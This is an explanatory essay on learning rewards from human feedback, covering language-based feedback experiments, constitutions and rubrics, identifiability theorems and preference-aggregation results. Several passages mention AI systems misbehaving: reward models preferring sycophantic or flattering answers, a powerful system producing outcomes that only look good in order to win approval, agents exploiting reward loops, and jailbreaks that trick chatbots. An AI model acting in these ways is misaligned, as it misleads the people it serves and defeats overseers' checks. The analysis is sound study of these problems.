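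The evidence does not suggest that a handful of labels is enough. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, even though they were built from pretrained language models. OpenAI also used far more comparisons for summaries than for an Atari game. Summarizing is a broader task than playing *Breakout*, so the larger number does not show that pretraining was useless. Still, these results make written instructions look like the more promising half of the proposal.

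### Learning a reward from what people say

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested how much a machine can learn about a reward function from ordinary language. They had 104 pairs of people, each made up of a teacher and a learner, play ten rounds of a game. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Some shapes earned points and others lost them, but only the teacher could see which. After each round the teacher could send the learner any message.

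Teachers praised or criticized what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds ("Keep it up excellent"), described the rewards themselves in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad"), and named something the learner should have done instead in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"). They tended to describe the rewards early on and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers then wrote a program to take the learner's place. It estimates how positive a message is, works out which shapes the message is about, and looks for rewards that would explain the sentiment. Suppose the learner has collected two pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Good job", which the program counts as +4. It then has

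4 = ⅔ × (value of a pink square) + ⅓ × (value of a yellow circle)

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If the teacher adds that yellow circles are bad, which the program counts as −4, the value of a pink square must be 8. (The real program allows for noise, so it adjusts its estimates gradually.) Praise leaves the same kind of ambiguity as a labeler's choice between two answers, and a description can remove it.

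A second version of the program also assumed that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", meant approval, and that shapes the teacher did not mention were not worth collecting. In live games with new teachers, the first version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the second 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own score, earned 44.3%. Both versions of the program learned from the same kind of messages, so the eight-point gain came from better assumptions about how people talk.

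Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, gave such assumptions a mathematical form. They used a theory from cognitive science called Rational Speech Acts, in which a speaker chooses among possible utterances with probability

P(utterance) ∝ exp(β × usefulness of the utterance)

where a larger β means a more careful speaker. This is noisy rationality again, applied to speech. The listener reasons backwards from the words to whatever would have made them worth saying. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob infers that she did not eat all of them, because "all" would have been more informative.

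In their experiment, people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or describe how much a feature like spots was worth. An instruction works well in the patch the guide can see but is useless where that mushroom doesn't grow. If a tourist will visit H patches, the usefulness of an utterance is

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

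Suppose an instruction earns a tourist 2 points in the current patch and none later, while a description earns 1.5 points in the current patch and 1 in each later patch. The instruction is better if the tourist visits only one patch, but over four patches it averages 0.5 points per patch, compared with about 1.1 for the description.

The 99 guides, who gave 2,772 pieces of advice, behaved much as the formula predicts. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit a single patch and descriptions for the others. A program that took their advice literally earned 0.79 points per later patch, while one that also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94. Two programs that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, because they inferred too little or too much from some of the advice. The best program did slightly better than one that was given the true number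 of patches, which suggests that the guides did not follow the theory exactly.

A technical choice in this study shows how value inference's old problem returns with speech. The researchers fixed the quantity that describes how reliably a listener acts on its beliefs. Letting it vary along with the speaker's β would have caused identifiability problems. A theory of how people speak is part of the planner, and data alone may not determine it.

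In both studies, the experimenters also assigned the rewards themselves, so they could check whether the programs had recovered them. The studies are good evidence that language communicates a known goal efficiently, but they provide much less evidence about people who are unsure what they want, since every guide could look up what spots were worth.

### Guidelines, constitutions and rubrics

In practice, language reaches a reward model mostly through written criteria that people or other models apply. Guidelines for labelers are the oldest form. The labeler interprets the guidelines, and the reward model receives only the resulting choice. A developer who knows that labelers favour long answers can tell them not to, but they may find this hard. Guidelines can also introduce new faults. For example, asking labelers to reward humility probably taught InstructGPT to hedge.

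In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model applies the criteria. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests, using written principles, and engineers train it on the rewrites. A model then judges which of two new answers better follows a principle. These judgments replace human labels about harm in the reward model's training data, but people still compare answers for helpfulness. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a principle and generate new comparisons for far less than it would cost to pay labelers again.

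Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Both companies have revised these documents over time. Such documents can set priorities between principles and give reasons for them, which a comparison between two responses cannot do. For example, a written principle can state that honesty comes before kindness when the two conflict.

For a single task, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. Yang and colleagues describe rubrics and language-model judges as ways to extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as creative writing, which have no exact answer for a program to check. People express their judgment in the criteria, and a model applies those criteria to as many answers as training requires.

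A rubric for medical advice might give 3 points for listing warning signs, 2 for saying when to see a doctor, and 1 for plain language. An answer that lists the warning signs in plain language scores 4, and one that lists them and says when to see a doctor scores 5. If the author swapped the last two weights, the first answer would win by 5 to 4. Deciding how much plain language is worth is a normative choice, but the author writes it down, so colleagues can read it and object. Labelers who weighed the same qualities in their heads would leave no such record.

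Writing a criterion down does not ensure that a model applies it correctly. In the experiment with Google's Gemma model, the reward fitted to its choices rose with sycophancy, although the constitution it was applying discourages sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also stress that model judges' scores remain proxies for what developers intend. A model judge's errors are also more consistent than those of a crowd of labelers. If one labeler in ten misreads a principle, the other nine limit the effect of the mistake, but a model judge that misreads it may do so in every comparison.

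### Speech is behaviour too

A serious philosophical objection to the whole proposal is that writing is itself a form of action. All the text a language model learns from is therefore part of the policies of the people who wrote it, and the theorem already assumes the observer knows those policies completely.

The three degenerate accounts of the cake eater therefore apply to her words as well. Suppose she says, "I want to eat less cake." On the greedy account, she finds saying this rewarding. On the anti-greedy account, she dislikes saying it and always does what she dislikes. On the indifferent account, she has no preferences and says it from habit. All three accounts predict that she will say the same thing tomorrow.

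An observer can infer her wishes from her words only by assuming that people's statements are evidence of their values. The table shows how much the inference depends on this assumption. Before she speaks, the observer thinks she is as likely to want to eat less cake as not.

| Assumption about speakers | Chance of saying it if it is true | Chance of saying it if it is false | Observer's belief that it is true, after hearing it |
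|---|---|---|---|
| Usually sincere | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Say it out of politeness, or not, regardless | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usually say the opposite | 20% | 80% | 20% |

If half of all people want to eat less cake, each row predicts that half will say so. The observer therefore cannot tell which row is right by counting statements.

The assumption of sincerity is still very useful, because it allows a person's words and deeds to conflict. If she says she wants to eat less cake and then has a third slice, the observer can count the slice as a mistake, which is the account most people would have preferred from the beginning. The assumption also rules out the reversed account, on which nearly everything she says about her wishes would be false.

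Language can also help with biased labels. Padding an answer with filler reveals labelers' bias toward length only if the experimenter assumes that the filler is worthless. If the labelers say they don't value length for its own sake, she can base that assumption on what they said.

There is a good reply to the suggestion that people always say the opposite of what they mean. If everyone said "I want cake" only when they didn't, the words "I want" would come to mean "I don't want". Philosophers of language such as Donald Davidson have held that we cannot interpret people's words at all without supposing that most of what they say is true, an idea known as the principle of charity. But this principle is itself a rule for interpreting behaviour, so anyone who uses it to justify assuming sincerity has accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's point and chosen a normative assumption. It also covers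 only most statements, so it does not rule out a systematic bias in the rest.

The mushroom experiment offers some support for relying on what people say. A speaker who cared only about the tourist's score would sometimes exaggerate, for example claiming that spots were worth 2 points when they were worth 1. Sumers and colleagues found that guides regularly gave the true value even though exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. The guides were more truthful than the researchers' model of a helpful speaker. But nobody in the game had anything to gain by misleading a tourist.

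### Where people's statements mislead

Outside such experiments, people often do have something to gain from being insincere. An applicant tells an employer that salary is not important, and a company advertises that it cares deeply about its customers' privacy. A language model learns from these statements along with sincere ones. It can learn to tell many of them apart, because people also write about why applicants and companies say such things. But the model is then relying on other people's judgments about sincerity, and many writers can make the same mistakes.

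Honest people misdescribe themselves as well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases. A labeler who likes long answers may say she prefers them because they are more thorough, and an engineer who believes her will record the bias as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore reject the shortcut of asking people how rational they are, because the answers also depend on a person's history and on how the question is worded.

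A sincere and perceptive speaker may still contradict herself. In January she says that she wants to train for a marathon, and in March she says that the training isn't worth it. Someone inferring her values could give more weight to what she says when she is calm, to her most recent statement, or to what she would say after hearing the best arguments on both sides. These rules can lead to different conclusions, and choosing among them requires a further normative assumption that she may not share.

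Disagreement between people raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Some families think it respectful to correct an older relative's mistake privately, while others think it respectful not to correct it at all. A pretrained model has learned both ideas of respect, so the principle "be respectful" may not determine which one it applies. Whoever writes the constitution or rubric can add detail until it does, but the result then reflects the writer's own view of respect, which not everyone will share.

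Language has an advantage over behaviour in cases that nobody has yet encountered. A guide can warn a tourist about a poisonous mushroom that grows in none of the patches they have visited, whereas a record of choices contains nothing about it. Leike and colleagues suggested using language to give feedback on outcomes that must never happen, much as people learn about dangers from stories.

But words are clearest in the situations where people have often used them. Two readings of "respect privacy" might have the same implications for diaries, letters and medical records, but different ones for a machine that can guess someone's illness from the way they walk. The same problem arises on a small scale when a user tells an assistant to keep an answer short, because the user may mean this answer or every answer from now on.

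### The dispute over what GPT-4 showed

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, its common sense about everyday moral questions led some people to ask whether earlier fears about AI had been mistaken. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) directed the question at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long argued that AI alignment would be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish in a way that harms her. The person also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, along with more conditions than they could have listed.

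Barnett distinguishes three things that an AI system might do: understand what people value, give people a usable function that rates how good any outcome is, and care about human values in the sense of being moved to act on them. He calls the second solving the value identification problem. Understanding is not enough to solve it, because a system that understood perfectly could lie or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he thought it was on its way to solving the identification problem about as well as an ordinary person could. One could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a sensible answer.

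Barnett expected MIRI to reply that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. He quotes Soares, who recalled people arguing that an AI could of course work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the difficulty was making it care. Barnett accepts that MIRI expected this to be difficult but denies that it was the only difficulty they saw. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares described the critical work as designing a good process for learning values and then correctly connecting the result to the part of the system that acts. He had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

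These passages support Barnett on the historical question, because they show that MIRI's researchers worried about how to specify values as well as how to make a system pursue them. Barnett guesses that the researchers expected machines to understand language only shortly before matching humans in general, which would have been too late to be useful. One of them, whom Barnett quotes, concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted language abilities like GPT-4's so early.

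A stronger reply from the discussion of the essay is that answering moral questions as well as a person does is different from naming something that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued it without limit. Such a system might consider two theories of its goal, that it should do what people value or what they approve of. It could tell them apart by producing an outcome that looks wonderful to people but isn't. People would approve, and the system would conclude that their approval was the goal. Barnett considers this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay, which was about capturing the judgments people would actually make.

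A language model acting as judge can be overoptimized against, just as a reward model can, which lends some support to the stronger reply. But the objection matters most for ambitious value learning. Few people would now expect an AI model to flood a room when asked to fill a cauldron. For many bounded tasks like this one, a function with the judgment of a sensible person would be enough, so Barnett's evidence is encouraging there.

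GPT-4's abilities do not contradict the impossibility theorem. The model learned from writers who had already distinguished what people want from the mistakes they make, and it reproduces those distinctions. If the writers share an error, the model can reproduce that too, and nothing in the text marks it as an error.

Neither of the main positions in this dispute gave RLHF's developers much reason to study value inference. If Barnett is right, language models already supply adequate judgments about what is good. If the hard part is making a system care about what is good, a better method for inferring values would not make it do so. Only the objection about powerful optimization makes the accuracy of the inferred values a central problem, and developers training chatbots could regard that as a problem for later.

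### Whether language came early enough

The use of language models cannot explain the choices that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, because their reward models scored clips of Atari games and simulated robots and had not learned any human concepts from text. The only language involved was in the task descriptions that the contractors read. The choice formula and the 10% allowance for random answers were in place before any reward model could draw on what people had written.

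In an agenda published a year later, Leike and colleagues listed language as one of ten directions for future research. They imagined translating people's remarks into the rigid format that a reward model required, and pointed out that films and prose contain much information about human intentions. They estimated that labeling the roughly 500,000 hours of feature films in an online database would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour. As an alternative, they mentioned pretraining on such material without labels, which is how language models came to learn from text.

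Language better explains why the gap lasted. Once reward models were built from language models, and people or other models could apply written criteria, a developer who noticed a systematic error could respond by adding a sentence to a guideline or rubric, such as "Do not prefer an answer because it is longer." That takes a minute, while adding a term for length bias to the loss function takes research. The sentence is a normative assumption, since it classifies an attraction to length as a mistake. Some of the assumptions that the theorem requires may therefore have entered practice in plain English, where someone comparing loss functions from 2017 and 2026 would not find them.

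Such a sentence is a rough substitute for a model of human error. It does not state how strong the bias is, and people write it only after someone has noticed the problem. A model's knowledge of a fault also does not ensure that its training will penalize the fault. A language model can explain what is wrong with flattery, yet Sharma and colleagues found that reward models built on such models sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one.

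## Where has the theory influenced reward modeling since?

Written guidelines can bring normative assumptions into RLHF without changing the loss function. Since 2020, researchers have also examined the loss function itself, asking which rewards can be identified from comparisons and what happens when people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Most of this theory came after the practice it describes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward comparisons leave, and noted that nobody had formally done so before. This was five years after Christiano and colleagues introduced their method. Skalse and colleagues present their framework as addressing an open problem in Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda, so in this case RLHF's developers influenced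 which problems the theorists chose.

### What comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues start from the observation that ambiguity matters only if it changes what an engineer does with the reward. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

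f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The data pass this test when the only ambiguity is the constant that one can add to a reward model's scores.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which comparing outcomes cannot reveal the best policy. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability, where losing is worth −10. A labeler who compares outcomes and never makes a mistake will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, whether a win is worth 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if a win is worth 11, so the agent should take it, and −0.5 if a win is worth 9, so the agent should refuse. The labeler's comparisons are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help.

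Labelers who make mistakes can reveal more. Suppose they follow the Bradley-Terry formula with every reward multiplied by 0.1, which makes their choices fairly noisy. They then prefer winning to safety 75% of the time if a win is worth 11, and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. With enough comparisons, an engineer could tell which value is correct. Skalse and colleagues prove that with noise of exactly this form, unlimited comparisons of every possible clip would determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. They would even determine the constant, because they would include clips of different lengths, down to an empty clip worth 0. Labelers who compare two answers to a prompt never make that last kind of comparison.

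The extra information comes from the assumed form of the labelers' mistakes. If labelers instead answered at random 10% of the time and otherwise always chose the better outcome, they would pick the win 95% of the time in both cases, and the engineer would again learn only the order. The proof therefore takes the planner as given and does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also become harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and an observer who sees only which actions people take infers that the action is worth 5 on average. X could be worth 10 and Y nothing, or the reverse. If X becomes nine times as likely as Y, the action is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Comparisons of the outcomes themselves would settle this, which gives them an advantage over watching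 behaviour. But they still leave open the reward of any outcome that could not occur in the environment where the engineer collected them.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each kind rules out rewards that the other allows. But most of the kinds they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

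### When people choose differently from the formula

Those results assume that the model of how people choose is correct. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong such a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They studied IRL, where the observer sees a policy rather than comparisons.

Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes noisy rationality identifies the best policies correctly as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how noisy people are. A model that assumes perfect rationality isn't robust to any error. As an example of noisy rationality, suppose a person with three options chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that A's value is 0.7 above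 B's and B's is 1.1 above C's. If the person actually chooses her favourite most often and picks between the others from habit, the observer is still right that A is best, but C may be better than B.

RLHF usually penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point, so the size of the score differences matters, whereas a system that simply picked the best option would only need to know which one it was. If only the top answer is scored correctly, RLHF may still train the wrong balance among the others.

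The model must also include an assumption about how much people discount later rewards. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this is not guaranteed. The paper measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. The usual models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large on this scale, however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one.

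To see why, suppose an observer assumes that a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, when it really loses 2%. The observer can attach any number Φ to each state and, for every move from a state s to a state s′, add this to the reward:

0.99 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long sequence of moves, the additions cancel at the assumed rate and leave behaviour unchanged, so observing behaviour cannot rule them out. At the true rate, however, each arrival in s′ leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′). If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the remainder is 10 points, which outweighs ordinary rewards of 1 or 2.

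This is a worst case, and a learning algorithm biased toward small rewards would be unlikely to choose a Φ of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is not excluded. They still conclude that engineers should be cautious when using IRL to learn what people prefer, and should examine the learned rewards carefully.

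The discount result matters little for a reward model that scores single answers, because there are no later rewards to discount. It matters more when developers train agents that act over many steps.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues questioned a different part of the 2017 formula, the assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. One clip might show a car speeding toward a wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car swerving and scraping the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the second driver.

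They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given state. Suppose each step costs 1 point and an agent starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. If it takes two steps toward the goal, it has lost 2 points and has three steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. If it takes two steps away, it has lost 2 points and has seven steps left, and its regret is 4. The rewards in both clips add up to −2, so the 2017 formula predicts an even split. With regret in place of summed reward, the same formula predicts that 98% of choices will favour the agent that approached the goal.

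To test this, Knox and colleagues had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants learned these values by driving the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and agents trained on rewards learned with the regret model behaved better. Agents trained with the summed-reward model did worse than moving at random when the researchers left out some extra pairs they had collected specifically to help that model.

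As in the mushroom experiment, the researchers had assigned the goal, so the result is weak evidence of what people value. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize the best available decision. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult in the delivery task, but the regret model still did better.

They also found a case in which adding a constant to every reward, which is usually harmless, causes serious harm. Adding 2 to every reward in the walking example turns the penalty of 1 point per step into a reward of 1 point. Comparisons of clips of equal length come out the same because both sums rise equally, but the agent now does best by never reaching its goal. This cannot happen when every episode has the same length. Many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues in 2017, ran their tasks that way, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may be part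 of the reason. If so, practitioners worked around an identifiability problem before anyone proved it existed.

### Why the wrong assumption worked

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the summed-reward model succeeds despite describing people so poorly. They argue that engineers have been learning advantages rather than rewards. When people's preferences follow regret, fitting the standard formula recovers each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

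An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still behave correctly. Its total reward can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time. In the walking example, each step toward the goal scores 0 and each step away scores −2, so the agent heads for the goal. The scores also make learning easier, because each one already reflects everything that follows from the action. An agent could skip reinforcement learning and take the highest-scoring action in each state.

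The argument is less secure for learned scores, which contain errors. If the errors made the scores around a loop add up to more than 0, an agent could score more by repeating the loop forever than by reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on how much an agent can score from such loops.

They apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT and to DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Developers of such systems usually train the model on each answer as if the conversation ended there, although people may go on talking. This would be a mistake if the reward model measured only an answer's immediate benefit, but if labelers also judge where the answer leaves the conversation, its score already accounts for what may follow. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the systems were built, and their developers did not need it. It may be more useful in practice to someone designing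 a new method, because it suggests a simpler one.

### What labelers think the agent can do

The best decision for an expert may be a bad one for a beginner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeler who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car gets through and −10 if it falls, and the long road is worth 0. If the labeler expects the car to fall 10% of the time, the short road seems worth 8 on average, so the labeler prefers it. If the trained car will actually fall 60% of the time, the short road is worth −2, and the label teaches the car to take the worse road.

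Their model replaces the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the labeler expects from the agent. In a simplified setting with error-free labels, they prove that a mistaken belief about the value of one action lowers the trained agent's total reward by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the size of the mistake and γ is the discount factor. With a mistake of 1 point and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 10 points.

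In a small test, Dandekar and colleagues then simulated agents that crossed a grid with cliffs, and labelers who held different beliefs about how often the agents moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, labelers who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.9, while those who expected random moves trained it to 3.5 at most. Accurate beliefs also gave the best results when the agent moved at random 30% or 50% of the time. But when it did so 10% of the time, labelers who wrongly thought it never did trained it to an average of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for labelers who knew the true rate.

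They also tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. Some participants watched a simulated car drive well, others watched one drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Participants who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), with 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

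The finding makes labels harder to interpret. Someone who prefers the cautious car may care a great deal about safety or doubt the car's abilities, and either reason produces the same label. But developers can use the finding without resolving this ambiguity. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them examples of its current behaviour as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, since a developer who hid the crashes could steer the labels toward a preferred result.

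### Pooled labels as an election

A reward model is trained on labels but not on the circumstances in which people gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, mood or instructions.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions using feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the customers value an answer about the grant at 4 and an answer about something else at 5, while the other 20% value them at 10 and 2. The grant answer has a higher average value (5.2 versus 4.4). But if everyone picks the answer they value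 more, it loses 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it lower.

With two answers, the larger group of labelers wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, the standard formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the other options. This holds when labelers compare every pair equally often. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

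| Answer | Share of wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model will therefore rank B first, even though 60% of labelers prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time. Without C, A would have ranked first. The model's ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers the labelers saw.

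B is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of labelers rank A last. But developers choose this rule without knowing it. Labelers can also benefit from misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A, the group's first choice, would win.

Sometimes the pooling is harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model will usually rank answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. The low-income students in the example would make the same choices whether the grant answer was worth 10 or 2.1 to them, but it is the better answer on average only if it is worth 10.

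As a partial remedy, they trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that the score depends on something missing from the model's input. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, to check how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

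| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Predicts labelers' choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a safe answer averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, but if the scores follow bell curves, the lowest 1% of its scores fall below about −5, compared with about 0.3 for the safe one.

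These figures measure which responses reward models score higher, not how often a chatbot trained with them would misbehave. Judging responses by the low end of their score range is also a normative choice, since it gives the most weight to the least satisfied labelers. That seems right for dangerous requests, but it could make an assistant too cautious on subjects where people merely have different tastes. The strongest part of this work is its diagnosis that some jailbreaks stem from labelers following two sets of instructions, which a single score cannot distinguish. Siththaranjan and colleagues could detect this mixture without being told about it. When developers have recorded which instructions each labeler followed, they can simply train two reward models.

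### Has any of this reached production?

Surveys have made these problems easier for practitioners to find. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that developers could address within RLHF from more fundamental ones, including the difficulty of representing a person's values with a reward function. In 2025, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar reviewed the training of language models as a form of IRL. This description could lead engineers to methods and warnings they would otherwise miss, though it does not change the loss function, because fitting a reward to people's choices already counts as IRL in a broad sense.

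Evidence that production systems have changed is much harder to find. In 2023, Knox and colleagues listed InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Sparrow, Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems whose developers had learned rewards in the standard way, and Lambert's 2026 textbook still presents the Bradley-Terry loss as the usual choice. Regret-based and belief-based models have therefore not become standard, though some laboratories may use them without disclosing it.

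Meta gave practical reasons for each of its changes to reward modeling in Llama 2 and Llama 3. For Llama 2, labelers also rated how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta added a term to the loss function that required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model had trouble doing well at both. This separation removes the hidden context in Anthropic's comparisons, but Meta made the change several months before Siththaranjan and colleagues published their theorem. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the preference-strength term because it helped less as the data grew.

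Influence on data collection would be even harder to detect, because it leaves the loss function unchanged. Developers who followed Dandekar and colleagues' advice would show labelers what the current model does before asking for their preferences. Anthropic exposed its crowdworkers to its newest assistants through rounds of feedback in 2022, three years before that advice appeared, but it ran those rounds to improve its reward models.
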